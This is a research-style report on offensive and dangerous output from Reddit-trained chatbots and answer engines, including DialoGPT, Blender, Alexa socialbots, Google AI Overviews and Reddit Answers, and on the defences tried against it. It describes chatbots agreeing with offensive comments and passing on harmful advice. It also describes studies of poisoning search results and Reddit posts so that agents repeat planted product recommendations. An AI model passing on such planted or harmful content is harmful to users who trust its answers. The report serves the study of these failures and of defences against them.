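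It would also miss some signs of agreement, such as "this", "took the words out of my mouth", "lol yes" or a story that supports what the other person said. Facebook's Blender often agreed with offensive comments by starting its reply with "I know, right?"

Applying the same word list to the preceding comments would catch replies such as "I agree" to a comment containing a slur. But it would also delete replies that object to the slur, and it would miss agreement with politely worded racism.

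To tell these cases apart, a program has to judge whether the first comment is offensive and whether the second supports it. Baheti and colleagues trained classifiers to do both. Their best one had an F1 score of 0.71 for offensiveness, but none scored above 0.46 for recognising agreement, even between a comment and its direct reply. Stance is hard to classify because it depends so little on particular words. "Oh really?", for example, can express disagreement. A longer word list wouldn't do better than these classifiers, which date from 2021, but current language models probably would.

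### Training DialoGPT to be less agreeable

Baheti and colleagues tried two ways of making DialoGPT's replies safer. They first used their classifiers to label replies in a new collection of Reddit threads, keeping about 250,000 examples labelled with fairly high confidence. In one method, they trained DialoGPT further on only the safe and neutral replies. In the other, they trained it on all kinds of replies, with a tag in front of each showing its kind, then used the "safe" and "neutral" tags when generating replies.

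They tested both versions on 250 threads that ended with an offensive comment. Two people judged each reply, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Model | Made sense | Agreed with the offensive comment | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, trained on safe and neutral replies | 77.2% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, trained with tags | 84.0% | 21.6% | 22.8% |
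| Blender | 91.2% | 26.0% | 13.6% |

Training on safe and neutral replies reduced the number of offensive replies from 65 to 46 (29%). The number of replies that agreed with the offensive comment fell from 53 to 43 (19%), but a difference of ten replies in a sample of 250 could easily be chance. The tags made little difference to either number.

Blender was the least offensive of the four models but the most likely to agree with offensive comments. Its second round of training, on polite conversations, seems to have taught it to avoid insults but not to avoid agreeing with them. A developer who measured only insults would have thought Blender much safer than DialoGPT.

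In the automatic test on 500 threads, a classifier judged 29.6% of DialoGPT's replies offensive, along with 41.0% of GPT-3's and 19.6% of Blender's. The figure was 29.8% for Reddit users replying to a similar set of 500 threads. By this measure, even after two rounds of filtering, DialoGPT gave offensive replies to offensive comments about as often as the people it had learned from. It swore less often, using a listed word in 5.6% of its replies compared with 16.6% of theirs.

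### Toxic replies to ordinary comments

ToxiChat consists mostly of threads chosen because they were likely to be offensive. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) looked at replies to a much larger and more ordinary selection of comments. They sampled a million comments from four popular subreddits and another million from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its toxicity.

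They used the comments as messages to two chatbots, BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. Both were trained on Reddit data, and TwitterBot was then trained on tweets. Neither is a test of a word blacklist like DialoGPT's. Blender's filtering rules had hardly anything to do with offensive language, and Roller and colleagues say the smallest Blender model was trained on Reddit data that was filtered even less than the other models' data.

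Si and colleagues scored every message and every reply with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They report toxic replies as a share of all exchanges, but the table uses their figures to show how often each kind of message got a toxic reply.

| Source of the messages | BlenderBot-small, toxic messages | BlenderBot-small, other messages | TwitterBot, toxic messages | TwitterBot, other messages |
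|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan politics board | 11.3% | 7.3% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| r/politics | 6.5% | 1.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| r/worldnews | 5.0% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| r/funny | 4.3% | 0.6% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| r/movies | 4.0% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 1.0% |

Among the Reddit messages, a toxic message was roughly six to eight times as likely as any other to get a toxic reply. But most messages weren't toxic, so between 38% and 48% of the toxic replies followed a message that Perspective classified as harmless. Making a chatbot change the subject whenever the user was abusive would have prevented only a little over half of the toxic replies.

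A chatbot that sends a million replies a day would send 10,000 toxic ones even at a 1% rate. But each message in this experiment was a single Reddit or 4chan comment without the rest of its thread. Some of the replies probably went wrong because even a person couldn't have known what the comment was about.

Si and colleagues also tested DialoGPT and two larger versions of Blender. In polite conversations written for research, Perspective flagged none of DialoGPT's replies and 0.7% of each Blender model's. Toxic replies were much more common when the researchers used messages that looked harmless but were meant to provoke them. Across three sets of these messages, DialoGPT gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic message in 8.3% to 10.7% of exchanges, the medium-sized Blender in 3.3% to 4.0%, and the largest Blender in 6.7% to 10.6%.

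Shutterstock's word list matched none of DialoGPT's replies in any of the tests, although Perspective classified roughly 320 replies as toxic in one set of about 3,000.

Perspective was often wrong, however. Three of the researchers read 950 messages and replies, and at least two of them agreed with Perspective on only 53% of those it had flagged as toxic. It also missed 36% of the ones they considered toxic. For example, it flagged "it just makes you look silly" but not "i don't know a single black person who is successful". Because it made mistakes in both directions, its totals are probably more accurate than its individual judgements.

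A second classifier, with stricter criteria for flagging replies, labeled only 3.3% to 3.7% of DialoGPT's replies to the provoking messages unsafe. So the choice of classifier alone could change the result about threefold.

Si and colleagues think DialoGPT did worse than the medium-sized Blender because of its training data, since the two models are about the same size and Blender's last round of training used much safer conversations. That's plausible, but the models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

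### Personal attacks

An insult can attack someone's character without being obscene. In *Nice Try, Kiddo*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied replies that attack the person who wrote a post instead of answering what they wrote. They collected 14,585 Twitter posts about Black Lives Matter, the MeToo movement against sexual violence, veganism or working from home. Each post came with a reply from another user, and the researchers generated a second reply with DialoGPT.

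One person wrote that others were misrepresenting Black Lives Matter. DialoGPT replied, "I hate how much of a victim complex you guys have." The reply contains no swear word or slur.

In the first round of labelling, annotators read 300 of DialoGPT's replies on each subject. They recorded 56 personal attacks in the replies about Black Lives Matter, 36 for MeToo, 28 for veganism and 15 for working from home. Twitter users made more attacks on the first two subjects, with 91 and 87. Sheng and colleagues had picked half the replies for containing phrases such as "you are", which often introduce an attack, so these numbers aren't typical rates. But the order was the same when they ran a classifier trained on the labels on all the replies.

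Sheng and colleagues argue that this pattern does extra harm to people who already face discrimination, because they are most likely to discuss these subjects and to be attacked for it. A chatbot may give a sneering reply to a Black user who mentions a protest, when it would have replied pleasantly to the same user about home offices.

Some of the attacks were too mild to call abuse. The most common type among DialoGPT's replies was an accusation of ignorance, and the instructions for annotators gave "You forgot an apostrophe" as an example.

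Sheng and colleagues also looked for phrases of three to five words that appeared far more often in attacks than in other replies. The strongest examples included "how can you", "don't know what" and "you're being a", which are too common in ordinary conversation to blacklist. Instead, they changed the decoder to avoid wording similar to many such phrases at once. This reduced the number of attacks and kept the replies about as coherent as before.

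Another experiment used four copies of DialoGPT, each trained further on Twitter users' replies about a different subject. The copies trained on subjects with more attacks produced more attacks, whatever they were replying to. The copy trained on replies about working from home produced fewer than the original DialoGPT. The four sets of replies differed in more than their number of attacks, but because every copy started from the same model, this is fairly good evidence that a chatbot learns to make attacks from its training data.

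Sheng and colleagues infer that DialoGPT's original data contained relatively many attacks. If so, the blacklist left them there.

### Stereotypes about religion and race

A model can also learn a prejudice without insulting anyone directly. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *RedditBias*, collected Reddit comments that people had labelled as biased, and made a second version of each biased phrase by changing the group. "Everyone knows jews are greedy" became "everyone knows christians are greedy". They then measured how predictable each version was to DialoGPT, using a quantity called perplexity. For a phrase of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

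$$PP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A low perplexity means the model assigns the words a high probability. Barikeri and colleagues counted the model as biased if the stereotypes had a lower average perplexity than the altered versions and the difference was statistically significant.

There were five comparisons, each with about 240 phrases. DialoGPT was significantly biased against Jews and Muslims, each compared with Christians. Its slight bias against women wasn't significant. The differences for race and sexual orientation were also insignificant and went slightly in the opposite direction.

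Barikeri and colleagues think the blacklist partly explains this. They believe people usually express racism and homophobia in openly offensive language, which the filter could remove, but often express religious stereotypes in milder sentences, such as ones that connect Islam with danger. If they are right, the blacklist reduced some prejudices much more than others.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since it didn't include a version of DialoGPT trained without the blacklist. Word frequency could also affect the perplexity of every pair, because a model may assign a higher probability to whichever of "christians" and "jews" is more common in its training data. And the test doesn't show how often DialoGPT would repeat a stereotype in conversation, only the probability it assigned to stereotypes the researchers had already written.

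Barikeri and colleagues then tried four methods of removing the bias by further training. Two of them removed both religious biases without making the model worse at conversation. But when the researchers used the methods on race, gender and sexual orientation, where the model had shown no significant bias, it tended to start associating the negative stereotypes with white, male or straight people instead.

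### Meta's suspicion about OPT

In 2022 Meta released OPT, a family of general language models, the largest about the size of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues trained it on web pages, books, news and other text, including Reddit comments from Pushshift (*OPT*, 2022). They kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which cut the Reddit data by about 66% but did not target offensive language. Soldaini and colleagues point out in *Dolma* (2024) that OPT's documentation doesn't discuss whether its developers filtered for toxicity.

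Zhang, Roller and colleagues tested the largest OPT model by giving it 10,000 sentence openings and generating 25 continuations of each. Its continuations were more toxic than those of GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They suspected that unmoderated social media text in the training data had made OPT more familiar with toxic language, and so more likely both to produce it and to recognise it.

OPT was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 depending on how the researchers set up the task, compared with 0.35 to 0.67 for GPT-3. This fits their suspicion and the argument that a model needs to see some abuse to recognise it. But they also suggested that the difference may be due to safety controls OpenAI had added to the version of GPT-3 they could use. Such controls could have made GPT-3's continuations less toxic too.

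The Reddit comments in OPT's training data are a plausible cause of its toxicity, but the OPT paper doesn't show how much they contributed. The web pages in the training data also contain abuse, and Meta didn't report training a version of the model without the Reddit comments.

In a separate conversation test, OPT gave unsafe replies to 3.3% of safe messages and 56.7% of unsafe ones, compared with 2.8% and 25.0% for Blender. Zhang, Roller and colleagues concluded that anyone who wanted to use OPT as a chatbot should first train it further on carefully chosen conversations, and that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment".

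### How much did DialoGPT's filters help?

DialoGPT's results vary so much between tests that no single percentage can describe the model.

| Test | What DialoGPT replied to | Who or what judged the replies | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Polite conversations | Perspective | 0.0% |
| Si and colleagues | Harmless-looking messages meant to provoke | A stricter classifier | 3.3–3.7% |
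| *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* | Polite conversations | A classifier | 4.4% |
| Si and colleagues | Harmless-looking messages meant to provoke | Perspective | 8.3–10.7% |
| Baheti and colleagues | 2,000 Reddit threads, three-quarters of them chosen as likely to be offensive | People | 9.0% |
| *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* | 2,000 Reddit threads | A classifier | 21.4% |
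| Baheti and colleagues | 250 Reddit threads ending with an offensive comment | People | 26.0% |

The most surprising contrast is between the two tests with 2,000 Reddit threads. Baheti and colleagues deliberately looked for offensive threads, but their rate of offensive replies was less than half that of the other test. They used human judges and a decoder that picks partly at random among the likely words. The other test used a classifier and a decoder that compares several possible sentences and chooses the most probable. Either difference could have affected the rates more than the choice of threads did.

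Decoding settings affected how often the classifier flagged replies. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* reports that making DialoGPT write at least 20 tokens per reply lowered the flagged share from 21.4% to 10.0% on Reddit threads but raised it from 4.4% to 7.9% on polite conversations. The model and its training data were the same each time, so data filtering can't explain the differences.

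The same test included a model that Facebook had trained on Reddit data without a filter for offensive language and later used to make Blender. That model used a word from a list of unsafe words in 4.9% of its replies to Reddit threads, compared with 0.1% for DialoGPT. But the classifier flagged 19.3% of its replies as offensive, compared with 21.4% for DialoGPT. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that DialoGPT's filters removed nearly all the unsafe words without making its replies less offensive overall.

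That is probably too harsh. The two models differed in size and in how they were built, and DialoGPT started from a model that had already learned from web pages. Changing the length of the replies was enough to halve DialoGPT's figure, so a gap of two percentage points means very little. The roughly fiftyfold difference in bad language is much harder to explain by such factors. Baheti and colleagues and Si and colleagues also found that listed words were rare when they used other lists.

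To measure the filters' effect, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on the filtered comments and once on all of them. None of these studies did that with DialoGPT's blacklist or subreddit exclusions, so they can't show how many offensive replies the filters prevented.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* describes a similar experiment with a classifier. The researchers trained one model on all their Reddit data, a second on the 70% left after removing unsafe exchanges, and a third on the 30% left after removing everything by users whose posts were often unsafe. Both filtered models gave safer replies than the unfiltered one. The second was significantly safer than the third, even though it was trained on more than twice as much data, perhaps because many usually polite people occasionally write something offensive.

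Filtering the training data can make a chatbot less offensive. But DialoGPT's blacklist couldn't recognise insults made of ordinary words, so it may have helped much less than that classifier.

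## What happens when a system quotes or summarises Reddit comments directly?

A retrieval system or answer engine can give a harmful reply even if its model has learned nothing bad from Reddit, because the harm can come from a comment it has just looked up. Few of the best-known cases involve an insult or a swear word. The comment was usually a joke, a personal story or a disguised advertisement, and it became dangerous when the system presented it as advice.

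### What a comment loses outside its thread

Suppose someone posts a photo of a large spider in their bathroom and asks what to do, and the top reply is "Burn the house down." Everyone in the thread knows this is a joke. If a smart speaker repeats that reply to a child who has just mentioned a spider, the child doesn't get the photo, the other jokes or the comment explaining how to catch the spider with a glass and a postcard.

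Reddit users know they are reading a stranger's opinion, but when a search engine quotes or summarises a comment at the top of its results page, the answer seems to come from the company that runs the search engine.

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) measured what Reddit Answers leaves out. They asked it 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice and support subreddits, three times each. They then downloaded the threads it had drawn on and compared the comments it used with those it didn't.

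Of the comments Reddit Answers chose, 92% replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. It seldom chose replies to other comments, which is where people usually correct bad advice. In the invented thread about a sore knee, "Please don't, see a doctor" is a reply to the ibuprofen advice, so Reddit Answers would be less likely to choose it. The chosen comments were also posted earlier, typically 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest, so a doctor who commented in the evening might be too late to be chosen. Comments that moderators had marked as official were almost never chosen, though many of those are probably routine reminders about the rules.

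Votes give some protection. Only 0.53% of the chosen comments had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments, so dangerous advice usually stays out if readers vote it down. Votes are less likely to keep out dangerous advice written as a joke, because readers vote good jokes up.

Reddit Answers then rewrites what it has chosen. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the comments it quoted, but 0.06% of its answers. A reader who sees "It worked for me" knows that the evidence is one person's experience, and a summary tends to remove that clue. Swearing fell by 95% and the average toxicity score fell from 0.059 to 0.008. A word blacklist on the output would therefore remove very little, even if the advice was as bad as in the comments.

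Reddit Answers also quotes some comments and links to them, so users can follow the links to see the context. Goyal and colleagues didn't study how many users do.

Text from other sources loses its context in the same way. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) examined health answers from Google and Perplexity, including answers about the complications of 28 medical procedures. The answers often listed complications without explaining how rare they were, which could frighten someone away from a useful test even if every one was real. Alexa once suggested that a child try a dangerous challenge involving a power outlet. According to Infopackets' *Alexa Tells Child to Play With Power Outlet*, the wording came from a news site that was warning parents about the challenge. Excluding disreputable sources wouldn't have prevented this, because the news site was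 giving good advice.

### "Kill your foster parents"

In 2017 an Alexa Prize socialbot told an Amazon customer, "Kill your foster parents." In a harsh review on Amazon's website, the customer called the situation "a whole new level of creepy". The case became widely known in December 2018, when Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *'Kill your foster parents'*. People familiar with the matter told Dastin that an investigation had traced the remark to a Reddit post that the bot had quoted without context.

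Dastin doesn't name the subreddit or describe the thread. The sentence could have been a summary of a film plot or a tip for finishing a video game, and either would have been harmless in the original thread.

A word blacklist could have stopped this reply if "kill" was on it, as it was on Sounding Board's. A list of swear words and slurs would have missed it, and so would a list that contained only the phrase "kill yourself". Subreddit exclusion would have worked only if the post came from an excluded subreddit, which is unlikely if it was about a video game.

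Another socialbot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper". Dastin doesn't say where the bot got the description. No sensible blacklist would include "deeper", because people also use it about water, sleep and friendships. A person familiar with the incident thought the description was "almost impossible" for machine-learning models to catch. That was a reasonable view in 2018, when many classifiers processed one sentence at a time. A check that covers the whole conversation is much more likely to catch such a description.

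A third team, from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland, trained its bot on Reddit comments and found that it developed a nasty personality. The team then steered the bot away from risky subjects, but it still recited to a customer the entry on masturbation from Wikipedia, a source few developers would think of excluding.

Amazon declined to discuss individual cases with Reuters. In a statement to Vice, quoted by IFLScience, it said that the bots used changing data, some of it from the internet, so a bot might "accidentally ingest or learn from something inappropriate". The explanation covers two different faults, learning to be nasty and storing a bad post. A stored post is easier to fix, but the developers first have to find out about it, and here they seem to have found out from a customer.

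Amazon also called such cases "quite rare", given that millions of customers had talked to the socialbots. Three finalists had 1.7 million conversations between August and November 2018, and IFLScience called it impressive that so few had gone wrong. But Amazon didn't say how many bad replies there were, and the reply about foster parents came from the previous year's contest. The public knows about these cases because a customer complained or an insider talked to a journalist. Other offended customers may have switched the speaker off without complaining.

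By the time of the Reuters report, Amazon had given the teams tools for filtering profanity and sensitive topics. It also scanned transcripts and shut down offending bots until their developers fixed them. Amazon's head scientist for Alexa, Rohit Prasad, admitted that the company was "mostly reacting at this stage".

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing an overview that recommended using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit joke (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*).

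Google explained the error in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. It said that the overviews show only information backed by top search results, so they generally don't make things up as other chatbots might. That reliance on search results caused the error here, because the system repeated advice from a real, relevant comment without recognising it as what Google called "sarcastic or troll-y content".

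A word blacklist fails on this joke because the only suspicious word is "glue", and blocking it would also remove thousands of useful comments about broken chairs and school projects. A toxicity classifier would also pass the joke, since it contains no insults. A developer could exclude every subreddit devoted to humour, but that would miss jokes posted in cooking forums.

Google traced a similar answer, about eating rocks, to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. An exclusion list of satirical sites would have missed the copy. An output filter could have caught both answers, but only if it checked whether the recommended item was safe to eat.

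Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and humour, and of posts by ordinary users that could produce misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question and tightened the rules for health. Restricting sources by type of question is more flexible than excluding a subreddit, because Google can still use a forum for opinions about headphones while keeping it out of answers about medicine. But the system has to recognise which questions are risky, and it may miss those that seem harmless, such as a question about pizza.

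Fortune (2024) reported in June that, even after the changes, the glue answer still sometimes appeared when people asked how much glue to put on a pizza. It also cited an estimate by the marketing firm BrightEdge that Google had cut overviews from 84% of searches to 15%. Google disputed those figures and said the firm's sample of searches wasn't representative.

Google said the odd answers generally came from uncommon queries. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* accepted this for questions such as whether to cook spaghetti with gasoline, but pointed out that getting cheese to stick to pizza is an ordinary thing to search for. Platformer is right about the pizza query, which matters because a joke is most dangerous as an answer to a question people ask seriously.

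### Reddit Answers and heroin

In October 2025 a Reddit user was reading a thread in r/FamilyMedicine on the mobile app when the app displayed "Related Answers" written by Reddit Answers. One, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. Kratom is a plant extract that is illegal in some US states, and the US Food and Drug Administration warns that it can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

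Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* adds that the tool suggested that people with chronic pain stop their prescribed medicines and take a high dose of kratom instead. The user, a moderator, then tried other medical questions. Reddit Answers passed on a Reddit commenter's praise of heroin for pain. It also mixed potentially dangerous advice about fever in newborns with accurate advice. A worried parent may find the dangerous advice harder to spot in such a mixture than in an answer that is wrong throughout.

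Reddit told 404 Media that Reddit Answers already excluded private, quarantined and NSFW communities, as well as "some mature topics". If those exclusions worked as described, the advice came from ordinary public subreddits. A comment describing how someone copes with pain isn't pornography or hate, so neither the NSFW nor the quarantine label would apply.

An output filter with "heroin" and "kratom" on its blacklist would have stopped two of these answers, but it would also have stopped an answer about how to help someone who has overdosed or where to find treatment for addiction. It would have missed the advice to stop taking prescribed medicines and the advice about newborns. Adding words to the blacklist to catch that advice would also block good answers on those subjects, because they use the same words.

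Reddit responded by removing "Related Answers" on sensitive topics from the pages of individual posts. Filtering by subject makes sense there, because the person reading r/FamilyMedicine hadn't asked for the answer and lost almost nothing when it was hidden. But the change Reddit described affected where answers appeared, not which answers people got when they asked the tool directly. Engadget asked which topics were now excluded but had received no reply when it published its report.

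Moderators of health subreddits wanted to turn Reddit Answers off in their own communities and flag dangerous answers, but they could do neither. Careful moderation of their own threads wouldn't have solved the problem, because each answer combines posts from several subreddits. In the audit by Goyal and colleagues, a typical answer drew on about seven subreddits, and only about one in six of the retrieved posts came from the subreddit where the question originated.

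In the same audit, Reddit Answers refused roughly 106 of 10,000 questions in mid-2026, or about 1%. Some refusals cited safety, but others had little to do with it. In one, the tool replied that it couldn't go to the emergency room because it had no body. Two health subreddits, r/AskDocs and r/WomensHealth, supplied 1,000 of the questions. Even if all the refusals had been to those questions, Reddit Answers would still have answered almost nine in ten of them.

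Medical answers remained routine in the audit by Goyal and colleagues, which isn't necessarily a failure, since many health questions are safe to answer. They didn't ask doctors to judge the advice, so the audit doesn't show how many answers were dangerous. They also left out NSFW posts when they collected the questions, which probably removed some of the riskier ones.

When researchers repeated a question from one of the larger subreddits, Reddit Answers found exactly the same posts only 42% of the time. For smaller subreddits, it did so 25% of the time. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next answer to the same question will be good, and a moderator who reports a bad answer may be unable to reproduce it the next day.

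Moderators have since gained another tool, but it works on what people post. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators decide whether it flags the text for review or removes it. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026. A moderator could use it to remove more bad medical advice before Reddit Answers finds it, but only in subreddits they moderate.

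### Posts written for chatbots to find

A search engine repeated a Reddit user's joke about glue a decade after it was posted, which the user can't have expected. By 2026, companies were writing Reddit posts in the hope that a chatbot would repeat them.

In late May the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved medicines, but companies also sell untested ones for building muscle or slowing ageing. The moderators said such companies were using the subreddit to influence chatbots' answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

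PPC Land (2026) gives more of the moderators' account. Some marketers recommended a product in the comments, which one moderator considered an old and mostly tolerable practice. Others started broad discussions that attracted many genuine replies, then slipped in brand names as though users had mentioned them spontaneously. The accounts had ordinary posting histories, and some belonged to real people the companies paid. The moderators were especially worried that teenagers who wanted to grow taller might buy the drugs.

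Reddit is an attractive target because it is one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to company executives and outside studies mentioned in Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

The moderators' account is good evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots, but weaker evidence that they are succeeding, because PPC Land gives no example of an answer that the posts changed. Two experiments suggest that such posts could change answers.

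Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied deep-research agents, answer engines that run many searches and write a long report. Rather than post on Reddit, they altered the search results before one agent received them, adding a short recommendation for a supplement that doesn't exist. They gave the agent 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts, and it recommended the fake supplement in 46 of its reports, or 10%. The altered text reached the agent for only 99 questions, and the agent repeated the recommendation in nearly half of those cases. The agent was open-source and used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Newer commercial systems may be less likely to repeat planted recommendations.

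In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial services using real posts on public websites. Within seven days, eight of the services had cited posts about a concept the researchers had invented. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and one service cited the firm's material within an hour. These tests weren't specific to Reddit, and changing an answer about a real topic such as vitamin D would be harder, because planted pages about an invented concept have no other pages to compete with.

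Offensive-language filters do almost nothing against planted posts, which are polite. The only word worth blocking is the product's name, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Blocking "peptide" would remove the warnings along with the advertisements. Excluding r/biohackers would keep its planted posts out of new answers, but the companies behind them could move to another subreddit.

Zhang and colleagues tested three broader defences. The first blocked eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit and Wikipedia. This kept out any text planted on those sites, and the reports' automatic rating fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the rating is poor at detecting the loss of first-hand experience, which is the main reason to consult Reddit.

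The second defence used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, to flag planted comments. But the planted text was more predictable than ordinary comments, because a language model had written it and real Reddit users write messily. A filter that rejected unpredictable text would have removed genuine comments and kept the advertisements. The third defence compared finished reports with ones the agent had written from unaltered results. It also failed, because the affected reports resembled their clean versions more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another.

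The r/biohackers moderators moved discussion of peptides and hormones into weekly threads, which are easier to watch. They can't do much about older threads that chatbots may already have used. They also worry about punishing innocent users, since a genuine enthusiast and a paid one can write the same comment.

Reddit says it uses human reviewers and automatic tools against such campaigns. It reported detecting about 25,000 new posts and comments by bots each day, and a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam in the first quarter of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story. Without knowing how many bot posts and comments Reddit missed, we can't calculate its recall, the share it caught. The count also doesn't cover real people paid to promote a product such as a peptide.

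### How often does this happen?

Journalists report the most alarming answers, so their stories can't show how common such answers are. The closest published figure to a rate comes from Google, which said in its 2024 blog post that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview.

That is reassuring about the kinds of answer Google counted, which it says include potentially harmful or obscene ones. But Google didn't explain how it looked for violations, whether the glue answer was one, or how many involved Reddit. Counting unique queries also gives a question that one person asked the same weight as one that a million people asked.

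Goyal and colleagues measured a different kind of error in Reddit Answers. They split answers into single claims and used two automatic checkers to test 2,000 of them against the comments Reddit Answers had retrieved. One checker flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both, so the true figure is uncertain. An unsupported claim may also be harmless, and the praise of heroin would probably have passed this test because a user really had written it.

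*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm by testing how models answer dangerous questions with and without retrieved documents. The models gave the most unsafe answers when one of the documents contained the harmful information, even when the documents came from relatively safe sources such as Wikipedia. When none of the documents contained it, three of the models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. This supports the idea that the retrieved text itself can cause the harm. But the benchmark doesn't use Reddit, and its questions ask for dangerous information, so it doesn't test what happens when someone asks for safe advice, such as how to treat a sore back without opioids.

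A rate for one product wouldn't apply to the others, because they use Reddit to very different extents. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 with web search available, only 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) led to Reddit. Zhang and colleagues, whose questions included many about products and local services, found that about 7% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research did. Practically all of the citations in Reddit Answers lead to Reddit.

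## What works better than a blacklist, and at what cost?

Facebook (now Meta) published the broadest comparison of the alternatives in 2020, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Its researchers took a version of Blender with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tried to make it safer by changing the training data, restricting the decoder, and checking messages on their way in and out.

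To test safety, the researchers paid people to chat with several bots and provoke them into saying something offensive. They then had each system write the next reply in 180 of these conversations, and three people judged each reply. To test engagement, they showed other people one conversation with the modified system and one with ordinary Blender, and asked which bot they would rather talk to for a long time. A score of 50% is a tie.

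| System | Acceptable replies to hostile users | Preferred to ordinary Blender | Changed the subject in ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 24% | – |
| Blender | 55.0% | – | – |
| Blender, trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Blender with a topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Blender with a safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Blender with a safety classifier trained on hostile chats | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
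| The same, plus the topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Only the preference scores of 24% and 37% differ significantly from a tie. For most of the safer systems, the test showed no significant difference from Blender in how pleasant they were to talk to.

### Blocking words and filtering data

The blacklist had so little effect that the researchers left it out of the hostile test. Blender's decoder builds ten candidate replies at once, adding a word or part of a word at a time. The researchers made it drop any candidate that was about to include a listed word, so it had to finish the sentence another way. They tried two lists, including the one von Ahn posted at Carnegie Mellon.

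Both lists eliminated the listed words, with almost no effect on how closely Blender's replies matched human ones. But Blender could still put together an offensive reply from permitted words. In an automatic test on Reddit threads, a classifier flagged 7.9% of the replies with von Ahn's list and 9.1% with the other, compared with 10.0% without a list.

Filtering the training data worked better. The researchers tested this on models with 400 million parameters, because training the larger one from scratch several times would have cost too much. The classifier flagged 15.9% of replies to Reddit threads from the model trained on unfiltered data. Removing posts by authors who were often unsafe reduced this to 11.1%, and removing individual unsafe exchanges reduced it to 5.8%. Neither filter made the model measurably worse at predicting human conversation, even though the author filter discarded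 most of the data.

After a second round of training on polite conversations, the figures for the two filters were nearly the same, at 6.4% and 6.8%. All these figures may overstate how well the method works, because the classifier that scored the replies was probably trained on much the same examples as the one that filtered the data. The researchers didn't run the hostile test on the filtered models.

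### Checking messages on the way in and out

The most effective method used a classifier to check both the user's message and Blender's reply. If it flagged either, Blender responded with an offer to change the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics, chosen at random. This raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 87.2%.

The researchers got a better classifier by training it on the kind of conversation it would have to judge. Paid testers held 5,784 conversations with the bots. Many testers began by swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily, so the researchers told later testers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead. The bots then gave more offensive replies, which made better training examples. With the new classifier, Blender gave acceptable replies 94.4% of the time and changed the subject less often in ordinary chats.

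This classifier can catch harmful agreement that a word list misses. When a user described going to the park to steal people's belongings, ordinary Blender replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun." With the classifier, it offered to talk about Cheetos. Most of the improvement over the ordinary safety classifier came from the hostile examples, and including the earlier messages helped only slightly. On the hostile conversations, the ordinary classifier's F1 score was 61.0%, while the new one scored 78.3% without the earlier messages and 80.8% with them.

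The classifier still made mistakes. When a user asked Blender whether it had a least favourite country, it said that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the classifier let this through. The test may also favour the new classifier, because the 180 conversations came from the same collection exercise as its training data. And a bot that repeats the user's words could do well against subtle provocation but badly against plain swearing. Xu, Ju and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on toxic Wikipedia comments, in the conference version of the study, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021).

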